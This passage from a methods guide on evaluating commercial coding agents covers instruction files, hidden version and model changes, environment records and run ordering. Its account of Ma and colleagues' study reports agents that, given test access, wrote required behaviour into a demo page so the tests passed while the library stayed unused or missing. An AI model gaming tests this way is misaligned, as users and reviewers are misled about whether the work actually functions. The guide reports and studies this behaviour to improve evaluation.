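Hidden instructions can also contradict the user's. In April 2026, a brevity instruction lowered Claude Code's score on one evaluation by 3%. A user prompt that asked for a careful explanation before each edit would have conflicted with that instruction, and a study of the prompt could have had different results a week later. Instructions within a vendor's prompt can even conflict with each other. *Arbiter* (2026), an analysis of interference inside these prompts, found that Codex's 298-line prompt included instructions for both step-by-step plan tracking and parallel tool use.

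Contradictory instructions do not always matter, though. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which an instruction file usually told the agent to begin every function with a particular comment. In some sessions, a second file banned comments inside functions. The ban had no detectable effect on how often the agent obeyed the first file, and the statistical analysis gave evidence that there was no effect, rather than just failing to find one. The required comment was trivial to add, so a contradiction might have reduced compliance more if the instruction had been harder to follow.

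Sometimes the harness doesn't deliver the text at all. The version of Claude Code in McMillan's main runs, 2.1.92, did not load AGENTS.md by default, so McMillan's script had to add a line importing it. By August 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the tool loaded AGENTS.md whenever a repository had no CLAUDE.md, the tool's own instruction file. Adding an AGENTS.md file is therefore a different treatment in each version. In the newer one, having a private CLAUDE.local.md in the project also stops AGENTS.md from loading, without any warning.

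### One sentence in two tools

Instruction files are a convenient way to study prompts in commercial tools, because the tool loads the same text in every session. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what happens when such a file is out of date. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify print statements while every module used logging. Each project included a feature request that required four or five such choices.

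Xu and Wu gave the projects to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and to Codex with GPT-6 Sol. In half of the 320 runs, they told the agent, in a sentence added to the user's instruction file, to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagreed, and to report each inconsistency.

| Result | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex, without the sentence | Codex, with it |
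|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

This is strong evidence for a separate claim about each tool. The sentence shifted the agents' choices by about 87 percentage points in each tool, far more than any hidden change that Anthropic or OpenAI has measured and published.

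The sentence's effect on the tests was 21 points in Codex and zero in Claude Code. Codex had sometimes rewritten working modules to match the outdated file, and 17 of those 20 rewrites broke the project's original tests. Claude Code never did this, so it had no failures for the sentence to prevent. Someone who studied only Codex could have concluded that the sentence protects working code, and someone who studied only Claude Code that it makes no difference to the tests, but each would have been right only about the tool they tested.

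We can't tell from the experiment why the tools differed, because they had different models, harnesses and text around the instruction file. Claude Code introduces the file with a warning that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior", while Codex puts it inside a plain tag. Xu and Wu conclude that an agent doesn't need the emphatic wording to follow a stale file, since Codex followed one without it in 93.9% of its choices. This conclusion is sound for Codex, but the wording could still have an effect in Claude Code.

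Their main explanation is about one component of the tool, the model. Developers train models to rank instructions above text returned by tools, and the stale file reaches the model as an instruction while the code reaches it as tool output. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary how the file or the code reached the model. A more direct test would be to deliver the stale file as tool output and check whether the model followed it less often.

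The added sentence also contains two instructions, one to follow the code and one to report inconsistencies. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 runs and mostly followed the file anyway, so reporting alone was not enough to make it follow the code. Codex rarely mentioned conflicts without the added sentence, so being told to look for them may have helped change its choices.

### Conflicting results on instruction files

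Studies of ordinary, up-to-date instruction files have found much smaller effects, and their findings on cost conflict. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on real programming tasks. On 138 tasks from 12 repositories, developer-written instruction files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and raised costs by up to 19%. The success rate rose for every agent except Claude Code. Agent-generated files didn't improve success significantly either, and raised costs by 20% or more.

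The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The same file could therefore change an agent's behaviour a lot without clearly affecting whether it solved the task, so a within-tool claim has to name the outcome too. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, also took extra steps to find and read the instruction file, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put it in the model's input. Those extra steps come from the combination of model and harness, and another pairing might not have them.

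*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents finished faster with an AGENTS.md file. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) suggests that findings like this disagree because the same task can be harder for one tool than for another. An instruction file can't show a benefit on a task that the tool always passes or always fails. Of the 15 tasks Khatri gave to both Claude Code and Codex, six were borderline (sometimes passed, sometimes failed) for only one of the tools.

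That is a good reason to choose test tasks separately for each tool, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement about cost. Khatri describes the study by Gloaguen and colleagues as a study of Claude-based agents, but it also included Codex and found higher costs with it. The two studies also measured different things. An agent can finish sooner and still cost more if it processes a longer input.

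In Khatri's experiment of 288 runs, Claude Code succeeded in 55.6% of runs with the full file and 53.3% without it. Codex succeeded in 56.9% with the full file and 58.8% without it. Because the experiment used 15 tasks in one tool and 17 in the other, this is weak evidence that the files make no difference. Khatri calculates that a study of 17 tasks would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

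Khatri also removed AGENTS.md from each repository and inserted its text through the system prompt in Claude Code and the user's message in Codex. The comparison within each tool is fair, but it measures the effect of text delivered that way, which may differ from the effect when the tool loads the file itself.

McMillan handled a similar problem by making a narrower claim. Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of Claude Code than the other two models in the study, so any difference in its results could have come from the newer version. McMillan reported the Opus 4.7 results with that warning and didn't treat them as a test of the model.

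### Did GitHub Copilot become safer?

Component-level claims were hard to make even before coding agents. In 2022, Pearce and colleagues published a study of security flaws in code from GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code at the cursor. They gave Copilot unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a known type of vulnerability, then checked its suggestions by hand or with CodeQL, which scans code for flaws.

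*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part of the original study with a newer version of Copilot. Across 29 scenarios covering 12 types of weakness, 27.25% of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable, compared with 36.54% in the original.

The replication's introduction instead reports a fall from 35.35% to 25.06%. The 27.25% matches the detailed results, which list 112 vulnerable suggestions out of 411. The 25.06% is the same 112 divided by 447, a total that appears in the paper's discussion. The original's 36.54% is 209 out of 572.

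In February 2023, between the two studies, GitHub announced a system to block insecure Copilot suggestions. Majdinasab and colleagues name it as a possible cause of the improvement, which therefore may not mean that Copilot's model had learned to write safer code. The system targeted three of the 12 weaknesses: hard-coded passwords, SQL injection (letting a user's input alter a database command) and path injection (letting it reach files it shouldn't).

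The published counts give some evidence that the filter worked. The vulnerable share fell from 38% to 21% for the three weaknesses it targeted, but only from 36% to 30% for the other nine. However, the replication had to replace the original's CodeQL checks for hard-coded passwords and for one of the two path scenarios, because they no longer worked with the newer version. In that path scenario, vulnerable suggestions went from seven out of seven to none out of six, and it is impossible to separate the effect of changes in Copilot from the effect of the new check.

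Of the filter's three targets, SQL injection is the only one for which the paper reports no replaced check. Its share fell from 58% to 44% overall but rose from 48% to 70% in one of its three scenarios. Outside the filter's targets, the share for code that loads untrusted data unsafely rose from 29% to 61%. A model that had become safer in general would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

The data leave at least nine explanations open, and several could be true at once.

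| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A different model | The version of Copilot in the original is unknown, beyond its being a technical preview |
| GitHub's vulnerability filter | Larger fall for the weaknesses it targeted, but the checks for some of them changed too |
| A different client | The newer Copilot returned a random number of suggestions each time, so the researchers collected them over several rounds |
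| A different scanner | CodeQL went from version 2.5.7 to 2.12.4 |
| Different human judges | Each team judged four of the 12 weaknesses by hand |
| Stricter removal of duplicates | The original compared the text of the code; the replication compared its structure and ignored names and comments |
| Discarded code | The replication dropped suggestions that didn't compile, and some may have been vulnerable |
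| A different mix of suggestions | The number per scenario changed, in one case from 25 to 1 |
| Chance | The share fell in 19 scenarios, rose in nine and stayed at zero in one |

The published counts allow a rough check of two of these explanations. If each scenario had the same weight as in the original, the replication's figure would be about 22% instead of 27%, so the change in the mix made the fall look smaller and did not cause it. If every scenario were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 19 to nine would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Chance is therefore a less likely explanation for the overall fall, but it can't be ruled out.

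Scoring both sets of suggestions with the same scanner, the same judges and the same rule for duplicates would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty, if the original suggestions still exist. It would not separate the effect of the model from that of the filter, because the newer suggestions came from both together.

The replication can support a product-level claim. In Copilot version 1.77.9225, about 27% of the distinct, compilable suggestions for these 29 scenarios were vulnerable according to the scanner and the judges. This claim was useful to a developer deciding whether to trust Copilot in 2023, and it doesn't depend on knowing anything about the original version.

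### How far "as shipped" can go

Some researchers argue that unknown versions are not a problem if the question is about using the product. He, Miller and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. They found 806 projects on GitHub with Cursor configuration files, took the first appearance of such a file as the date of adoption, and matched the projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such files. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the adopters with the change in the other projects over the same months.

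Projects that adopted Cursor added about 29% more lines of code on average, but almost all of the gain came in the first two months. Warnings from a code scanner rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. The researchers didn't know which version of Cursor or which model any project used. They argue that this "does not compromise validity", because they were studying the effect of adopting the tool. They even see the variety as helpful, since the result averages over the ways people really used Cursor.

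The argument is right for that question, because the version is part of what a project gets when it adopts Cursor and so doesn't confound the comparison with projects that didn't. In terms of the formula, the study averages over the values of *H*, *M* and *S* that users happened to have between 2024 and August 2025. This reasoning doesn't show that the result holds for models released later, and He and colleagues accept that their findings may not last as the tools improve.

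The defence is weaker for explaining why the gain in speed disappeared. The researchers suggest that complicated code slowed the projects down and that some developers gave up on Cursor. Another possibility is that Cursor itself changed. The method removes trends shared with projects outside the study's Cursor group, but a bad Cursor release would affect only the adopters, so its effect would remain in the estimate. Of the 801 adopters in the analysis, 461 adopted Cursor after it made its agent the default in February 2025, and the study admitted no new adopters after March. Most projects would therefore have reached their third month at around the same time. However, projects that adopted earlier showed broadly the same pattern, so a single bad release in spring 2025 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

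The paper also suggests that language models may write overly complicated code because their training rewards passing tests more than readability. This is a claim about one component, the model, and a study of Cursor as shipped can't support it, because Cursor's harness, its system prompt or the way developers gave it work could also have made the code overly complicated.

The choice of statistical method may matter more to the quality findings than the unknown versions do. A second standard method, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, gave a 4% fall in complexity and a 10% fall in warnings, neither distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think this method had too little data per group, but they advise caution about the quality results.

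*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) applies the as-shipped defence to an experiment with agents. The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, with either Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and asked it to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library in another. In six runs the agent had no access to the researchers' 222 tests, and its libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12, the agent could run the tests and see which ones failed but could not read their code. Eleven of those runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

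Runs often scored high despite a poor result. In seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the agent put at least some of the required behaviour directly into a demonstration page, leaving the matching part of the library unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this for the unused parts by disabling the library's code. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed afterwards. In an Opus 4.7 run whose page used the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29.

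The main claim compares runs of the same tool with and without access to the tests, and it is well supported. The client version, task and starting files were identical, and the researchers checked the inputs byte by byte. However, the agent's instructions changed along with its access to the tests, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

In Ma and colleagues' study, the problem appeared in five of six runs with GPT-5.5 and two of six with Opus 4.7. Copilot CLI gives each model its own system prompt and tools, so the comparison between models needs a defence. They chose not to equalise the prompts and tools because "normalizing the harness would describe a system no user runs". They say that they compare products and make no causal claim based on the differences in defaults.

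This is a reasonable choice for someone deciding which model to select in Copilot CLI, although three runs per condition is very few. But the paper also calls the agents "Claude" and "GPT", and describes the first as "milder" and the second as "severe". A reader could easily take these as traits of the models and expect the same from Opus 4.7 in Claude Code or GPT-5.5 in Codex. The data don't support that. Separating the model's effect from the harness's, which the paper leaves to future work, would need a crossed design that runs each model in each harness. The name "Copilot CLI 1.0.56 with GPT-5.5" is clumsier but describes what the researchers tested.

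## Fixing the set-up and recording what the tool does

A label like "Copilot CLI 1.0.56 with GPT-5.5" isn't enough to reproduce a set-up. Two researchers could use that client and model with different accounts, effort levels and operating systems, and get different results without knowing why. Before the first run, a researcher should fix every setting the vendor lets users control and record the rest. Most of the examples here come from Claude Code, whose settings Anthropic documents at length. Other tools need the same steps, although their settings have different names.

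### Version, model and effort

The first step is to install a specific version of the client and turn off automatic updates, which in Claude Code means setting the environment variable `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` to 1. Otherwise the client may update itself during the study, and the remaining runs will use a different system prompt, tools or defaults. These differences can be large. In 2026, Willison noted that Claude Code's system prompt had recently shrunk by 80%.

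The frozen version must support every model in the study. Opus 5.5 needs Claude Code 2.1.280 or later and Sonnet 5.5 needs 2.1.284 or later, so a comparison of the two should use 2.1.284 or later for both. Otherwise the researcher may have to upgrade for one model only, as McMillan did for Opus 4.7. It also helps to read the vendor's later release notes, because they may list bugs that remain in the frozen version.

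The researcher should name an exact model. An "auto" setting lets the vendor choose, so the researcher may not know which model produced the results. Short names such as "opus" have a similar problem, because Anthropic points them at newer models over time. A full name such as `claude-opus-5-5` refers to one version, but the vendor can change a saved model choice. Version 2.1.257 of Claude Code changed saved choices of Fable 5 to the short name "fable", which pointed to Fable 5.1. Anthropic later did the same to saved choices of Fable 5.1, immediately on Pro and Max plans but only with the organisation's permission on Team and Enterprise plans. Passing the full name with the `--model` option at every launch avoids this, because that option overrides the saved value.

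Claude Code also uses a Haiku model for background work and can give parts of a task to subagents, which are helper agents with their own conversations. Both have separate model settings, so specifying the main model does not determine which models they use.

The researcher also has to decide how to handle requests that a safety classifier flags. By default, Claude Code switches to another model, but if `switchModelsOnFlag` is false, a flagged request in a scripted run ends in a refusal. The refusal is better for claims about Opus 5.5 because it keeps answers from Opus 4.8 out of the results, while the default is better for claims about the product because most users will have it.

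Reasoning effort also needs an explicit value. The variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` overrides the other ways of choosing a level for the session. Without it, the client may use a previously saved level or the model's default, which is medium for Opus 5.5 but "xhigh" for Opus 4.7. Even with an explicit setting, a script that sets effort to high will run at medium if an employer has capped it there. Claude Code prints a warning when the script's output is plain text, but when the output is JSON it sends the warning to a debug log, where it is easy to miss.

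The wording of a prompt can also change the effort level. In recent versions, typing the word "ultrathink" in the terminal can raise the effort level for that turn to xhigh. If prompt B contained this word and prompt A didn't, the study would compare two effort levels as well as two prompts. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` to a level below xhigh prevents the increase, though Claude Code still adds an instruction to reason more deeply.

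Anthropic calibrates the effort scale separately for each model, so two models set to the same level do not necessarily think equally hard. In its tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort on coding. A researcher who compares the two at "high" should describe the result as specific to that setting. Testing each model at several levels would show whether the ranking depends on the level chosen.

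### Account and feature flags

The researcher should then record the account type and how the tool connects to the model, because defaults have differed between plans. Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026) lists high effort as that week's new default for Team and Enterprise users and for those who paid through an API key or a cloud reseller. It does not mention the Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's later account of the reversal doesn't distinguish between plans, but Pro and Max users may have got the new default later than the others. Two researchers with the same client version could therefore have tested different effort levels that week.

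Plans have also differed in how much text the model can take in. In version 2.1.75, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a million-token window by default on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, but not on the Pro plan. On a very long task, Claude Code could have compacted the conversation at about 200,000 tokens for a Pro user and much later for a Max user. If an evaluation doesn't record the plan, a reader might attribute the difference to the model's memory.

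Feature flags can depend on a privacy setting. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that Claude Code fetches its flags from Anthropic's servers, but not when the user has turned telemetry off, and usually not when the model comes from a reseller such as Amazon Bedrock. Without the flags, Claude Code loses the advisor tool, which lets the model consult a second model during a task. On Windows machines with Git Bash installed, it may also run commands through Git Bash instead of PowerShell. A researcher who turns telemetry off may therefore be testing a slightly different tool from a colleague who leaves it on.

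The first session after an installation or upgrade can also lack some of these features, because Claude Code fetches the flags during that session. This is a problem for researchers who build a fresh container for every task, because every run is a first session. Running one throwaway session and then copying that container for each task should help. Turning off flag fetching would probably make the tool more stable, but less like the one most users have.

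### Memory, web search and project files

Saved notes can carry information from one run to the next. If Claude Code fixes a test with prompt A and saves a note about the cause, the run with prompt B may start with part of the answer. The researcher should either turn off automatic memory, using the Claude Code variable listed in *Environment variables*, or restore the same starting notes before each run.

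Web search creates a similar risk with tasks from public repositories, because the agent may find the published fix. Search results also change from day to day. Cutting the container off from most of the internet may not prevent searches, since a vendor can run them on its own servers. The researcher should therefore also disable the search tool and check the session traces for searches. If the study is about the product as people use it, search can stay on, but the traces should show which runs used it.

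Evaluators need a fixed list of extensions and instruction files, and a saved copy of each, because one forgotten plugin could add tools or instructions to every request. Claude Code's `--safe-mode` option turns off customisations such as the CLAUDE.md instruction file, skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks), external tool servers and hooks (scripts that run at set points). If an odd result disappears in safe mode, a customisation is a likely cause. Even in safe mode, the model still receives version-control status and directory names.

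### Microsoft's hidden variables

The machine a tool runs on can affect the result, so the next step is to run the tool in a container with fixed software versions, a neutral user name and a neutral path. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (July 2026) gives examples from the company's own tests of what can happen without these controls.

Microsoft gave the same prompts to four models on Linux and on Windows. Several of them used .NET, Microsoft's own development platform, on Windows but Python or Node.js on Linux. One model switched completely from Python to .NET, and its application code and deployment method changed too. The harness includes the operating system in the system prompt, so when a request is as vague as "build a REST API", the operating system can determine which technology the model uses, though a more specific prompt would override it.

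The operating system also determines which shell the agent uses to run commands, usually bash on Linux and PowerShell by default on Windows. Microsoft says that models write better bash than PowerShell because their training data contained far more bash. An agent could therefore do worse on Windows even if it wrote the same application code.

In another test, Microsoft checked whether agents would choose Azure, its cloud service, when the prompt didn't name a provider. The test ran under a user called "azureuser", and that name appeared in every file path and error message the agent saw. The agent chose Azure, but Microsoft couldn't tell whether it would have done so under a different username. Agents working in directories with names like "poc" (proof of concept), "demo" and "test" skipped authentication and simplified error handling, as if the code were disposable. A researcher might conclude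 that the agent doesn't normally add authentication, when it would have done so in a directory called "/workspace/project".

Microsoft doesn't report how many runs it did or how often each effect occurred, so some of the switching between technologies could be ordinary sampling variation. The "azureuser" problem exists regardless of those numbers, because the test was meant to measure an unprompted preference for Azure and the path already contained the word. Changing the user name takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the effect is usually small.

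Language servers are harder to deal with. These programs check code as a person or agent writes it and report errors such as a value of the wrong type. Microsoft saw agents correct such errors before finishing their turn, so the user never saw them and the build never failed. Without a language server, the same error would remain until the build and take extra turns to fix, and the agent might write more code that relies on it.

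A container can make runs more consistent but less realistic, because developers usually have a language server and a bare container may not. Consistency matters more when comparing two prompts, but the container should include developers' usual language server and settings if the evaluation makes claims about what they experience. Microsoft found that the operating system and the harness caused the most variation, and recommends matching those to the intended users first.

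The researcher should also decide whether to include a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library a project uses. Without one, the agent may install a newer version of a library in a later run. That is acceptable if the study is about how agents choose libraries, but otherwise it adds another difference between the runs.

Microsoft argues that silent updates to the model or harness don't make an evaluation unrealistic, because users receive them too. As with the Cursor study, this defence holds for evaluating the product as shipped, but not for comparing extensions tested on different days.

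### Session traces and model names

After fixing the settings, the researcher needs a record of what the tool did in each run. The simplest record is the session trace, which the researcher should copy to safe storage when the run ends. Claude Code deletes inactive traces after 30 days by default, according to *claude settings*, a third-party list of the tool's options. A researcher who first suspects a problem two months into a study may have no early traces left to compare. Raising `cleanupPeriodDays` prevents this.

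Traces are good evidence of an agent's actions, such as the files it read and the commands it ran, but weaker evidence of its reasoning. In interactive sessions, Claude Code receives redacted reasoning unless the user asks for summaries, and McCanna complains in *the text in claude codes extended thinking* that even the readable text in the local files is only a summary.

The researcher should also save the model name returned with each response, because the settings file contains only the model the user asked for. In the Codex case from February 2026, the settings listed GPT-5.3-Codex, but the response log listed GPT-5.2. Claude Code records the model that actually ran in a field called `modelUsage`. Saving this field matters most in scripted runs with JSON output, where Claude Code hides the warning that it has replaced an old model with a newer one.

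A returned model name is still only the vendor's label. It can reveal a switch only if the vendor's software reports it. It also doesn't identify the hardware or the server's settings, so it might not have revealed the faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025.

### Inspecting network traffic

The tool's network traffic provides more detail. The researcher routes it through a proxy, a program that relays messages between the tool and the internet, and configures the tool to trust the proxy's security certificate. The proxy can then decrypt each message, save a copy and pass it on.

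Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* reports a study of seven tools, carried out between July and September 2025. The security company ran each tool in a sandbox with a small Flappy Bird game written in Python. It asked the tool to explore the project, add a leaderboard that used a local database, commit the change and run the tests. Later prompts checked whether the tool would upload a file or read cloud credentials. Where possible, the company ran each tool with telemetry off, on, and on but blocked by a proxy.

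| Tool and version | Model | What the traffic revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1.0.85 | Sonnet 4 | The full history and tool list in each request, usually 200 to 300 KB; extra calls to Haiku 3.5 |
| Codex CLI 0.9.0 | codex-mini-latest | Small requests, all to one address; very little telemetry |
| Gemini CLI 0.1.21 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The project's path and file structure before each request |
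| Junie, in PyCharm | Sonnet 4 | The open file and recently viewed paths; extra calls to GPT-4o mini |
| Zed 0.201.6 | Sonnet 4 | The full history in each request, growing from about 50 KB to over 200 KB |
| Copilot, in VS Code 1.103.1 | GPT-4.1 | The chat history, with the repository's name, owner and branch |
| Cursor 1.5.9 | "auto" | Some prompts, output and uploaded files, but much data in a form the company couldn't read |

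The company had selected Sonnet 4 in both Claude Code and Junie, but both tools also called other models. Claude Code used Haiku 3.5 to detect new conversation topics, find file paths in commands and decide whether an action needed the user's permission, and Junie used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to summarise steps. A study that attributed either tool's results to Sonnet 4 alone would have left out a model that did part of the work. Junie's requests also included the file open in the editor, so two researchers with different files open could enter the same prompt but send different context.

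The tools have changed a great deal since 2025, so the study is most useful as evidence of what this method can reveal. It can't be used to rank the tools' performance, because they used different models and the company didn't measure the quality of the code they wrote.

Recording can also change the tool. One common way to capture Claude Code's requests is to set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the address of a local proxy. According to Anthropic, this turns off the tool search feature by default, so the researcher records a slightly different harness. Chaser Systems used a transparent proxy, which intercepts traffic without such a setting, because some components ignored the normal proxy settings. It still had to turn off two connection features in Cursor. A few runs without the proxy would help show whether recording affects the results.

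Traffic logs contain whatever the agent reads, including passwords. A study should use disposable credentials and check the logs before sharing them.

### Reading the client's code

When the client is open source, researchers can use its code to explain what they see in the traffic. For example, if a log contains two different system prompts, the code might show that a feature flag selects between them. The code has to match the installed version, and researchers still need the logs to find out which option a particular run used. Codex's code shows that the client fetches its prompt from OpenAI, but researchers have to check the traffic to see which prompt arrived.

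Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses across one quarter of 2026 and found that rules about the agent's behaviour were moving from system prompts into configuration. A researcher who saves only the system prompt will therefore miss more of the tool's rules than before, and should save the configuration as well.

### What happens beyond the client

Even complete logs from the user's machine don't show what happens to a request after it leaves. In the 2025 traffic study, Junie sent its prompts to a server run by JetBrains, the company that makes it, and not directly to Anthropic. A proxy on the user's machine could record the text sent to JetBrains but not the text JetBrains passed on, so it would miss any instructions added there.

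The same applies to any vendor's server. It might choose between several copies of a model, or use older hardware for some requests, as OpenAI did with Codex. It could also generate three answers and return only the best. In each case the client would receive a single answer, and the log could be identical. A careful record should therefore list server-side prompts, routing, hardware and discarded outputs as unknown, because an empty entry could suggest that nothing happened there.

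### The analysis of 6,852 session files

The most detailed public attempt to diagnose a coding tool from its session files is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), from April 2026. Claude wrote the text from benvanik's data. The analysis was the basis for GitHub issue 42796, which StanAngeloff shared on Hacker News under the title *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*.

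The 6,852 files came from four projects between 30 January and 1 April and contained 234,760 tool calls. Claude Code read 6.6 files for every edit it made from 30 January to 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. Between the same two periods, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The 6.2% corresponds to 72 edits, which implies about 1,160 edits in the early period, compared with about 14,900 in the later one. The early figures are therefore less certain, but the change is too large to dismiss as chance.

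benvanik argued that this happened because Anthropic had reduced how much the model thought, varied the amount with server load, and hidden this by redacting the reasoning. The session files no longer contained readable reasoning after 12 March, but each block of reasoning still had a signature. In earlier files, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning text. benvanik used this relationship to estimate that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February.

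Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the redaction only hid the reasoning from users and did not reduce it. Two other changes could have affected how much the model thought. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think, had launched with Opus 4.6 and became the default on 9 February. Medium effort became the default on 3 March (4 March in Anthropic's later account).

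In the same thread, the analysis's author objected that the problem persisted with maximum effort and with adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings were in place throughout, neither change could explain the decline. But the comment doesn't give the date they took effect, and the analysis doesn't list the effort level for each session. A dated record of each session's settings could have resolved this.

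Cherny also examined five transcripts from another user and reported that effort had been high on every request, but that adaptive thinking had left some turns with no reasoning. One user then said that turning adaptive thinking off made a huge difference, while the user who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results. Neither user reported a controlled comparison.

On 23 April, Anthropic publicly attributed the wider complaints to the lower default effort, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and the brevity instruction. The table compares benvanik's weekly figures with the dates of the known changes.

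| Week starting | Files read per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default; redaction begins; benvanik runs more agents |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Redaction reaches every session |
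| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Reasoning bug begins on 26 March |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end on 1 April |

Most of the decline came before any of Anthropic's three causes. The lower effort and the reasoning bug could have made things worse in March, but they can't explain why the ratio fell to 2.8 in mid-February. Anthropic added the brevity instruction two weeks after the logs ended. Redaction began on 5 March, so it can't explain the February decline either.

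Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking fit the February dates better, but a change in benvanik's work might too. An agent writing a new component has less to read than one repairing an old component. By early March, benvanik was running five to ten or more sessions at once across ten projects, up from one to three sessions. The analysis mentions this growth when it discusses cost, but doesn't adjust the reading figures for it. Comparing the same model within the same project would have been a simple first check.

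The evidence that thinking varied with server load is weak. Before redaction, the median signature length varied by a factor of 2.6 between hours of the day. Afterwards it varied by a factor of 8.8, and benvanik took this as a sign of rationing. But the 8.8 depends on a single hour with 13 blocks of reasoning. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the factor after redaction is also about 2.6. Anthropic also told Axios that limits on its computing power were not the reason for the change in default effort (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

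Two other figures need caution. A script to catch phrases such as "should I continue?" was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before that date. However, benvanik wrote the script in response to the behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that it wasn't running yet. The analysis reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March. It counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. The February request count is therefore almost certainly incomplete, and the true increase smaller.

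The session files are good evidence that Claude Code worked differently for benvanik in March than in early February. They are much weaker evidence about the cause, because several things changed together and benvanik couldn't undo any of Anthropic's changes to see what happened. Anthropic could test its changes this way, as it did with the brevity instruction, but its explanation covers complaints from many users and doesn't fully account for the pattern in these files.

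### An example environment record

Microsoft recommends attaching a list of the operating system, tool versions, model, harness and language-server settings to every result. The fuller record below is for an invented study in which Claude Code gets 40 failing tests with each of two prompts, for 80 runs. The settings are real, but the values are made up.

| Item | Entry | How the researcher checked it |
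|---|---|---|
| Claim | Prompt A against prompt B, within Claude Code | Written before the first run |
| Dates | 16–20 November 2026 | Start and end time of every run, in UTC |
| Client | Claude Code 2.1.318, automatic updates off | Version saved at the start of every run |
| Main model | `claude-opus-5-5`, passed with `--model` | `modelUsage` in every result |
| Other models | `claude-haiku-5-5` for background work; subagents on the main model | `modelUsage` and request logs |
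| Flagged requests | Refusal instead of a switch (`switchModelsOnFlag` false) | One refusal in 80 runs |
| Effort | High, through `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL`; no cap | Request logs and debug log |
| Context | Default window of a million tokens | No compaction in any trace |
| Account | Personal Max plan, connected directly to Anthropic | Account page saved on the first and last day |
| Feature flags | Fetching on; one throwaway session after installation | Client settings; values of the flags unknown |
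| Memory | Off | No saved notes in the container after each run |
| Web search | Off | No searches in any trace |
| Extensions | None | List of loaded tools in the request logs |
| Instruction file | One CLAUDE.md of 41 lines | Copy and checksum saved with the results |
| System | Ubuntu 24.04 container, bash | Same container image for every run |
| User and path | "dev", in `/workspace/project` | Paths in the traces |
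| Language server | None | Container's software list |
| Project software | Python 3.13, libraries fixed by a lockfile | Lockfile saved with the results |
| Records kept | Traces, requests, responses and final code changes | Copied out of the container after each run |
| Recording method | Transparent proxy | Four extra runs without the proxy |
| Unknown | Server-side prompts, routing, hardware, sampling settings and discarded outputs | Not visible from the client |

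## Ordering and repeating runs so that hidden changes do not bias the comparison

A researcher can list a vendor's routing, hardware and server-side prompts as unknown, but can't hold them constant. If one of them changes during the experiment, the order of the runs determines whether the change affects both of the prompts being compared or only one.

Running every task with prompt A and then every task with prompt B is the most convenient order, but also the most likely to bias the comparison. Suppose the two prompts are equally good, and a hidden change lowers the tool's fix rate from 75% in week one to 72% in week two. If prompt A is tested in week one and prompt B in week two, prompt A appears to be 3 percentage points better. If the researcher instead interleaves the runs, so that each prompt gets half of its runs in each week, both prompts score 73.5%.

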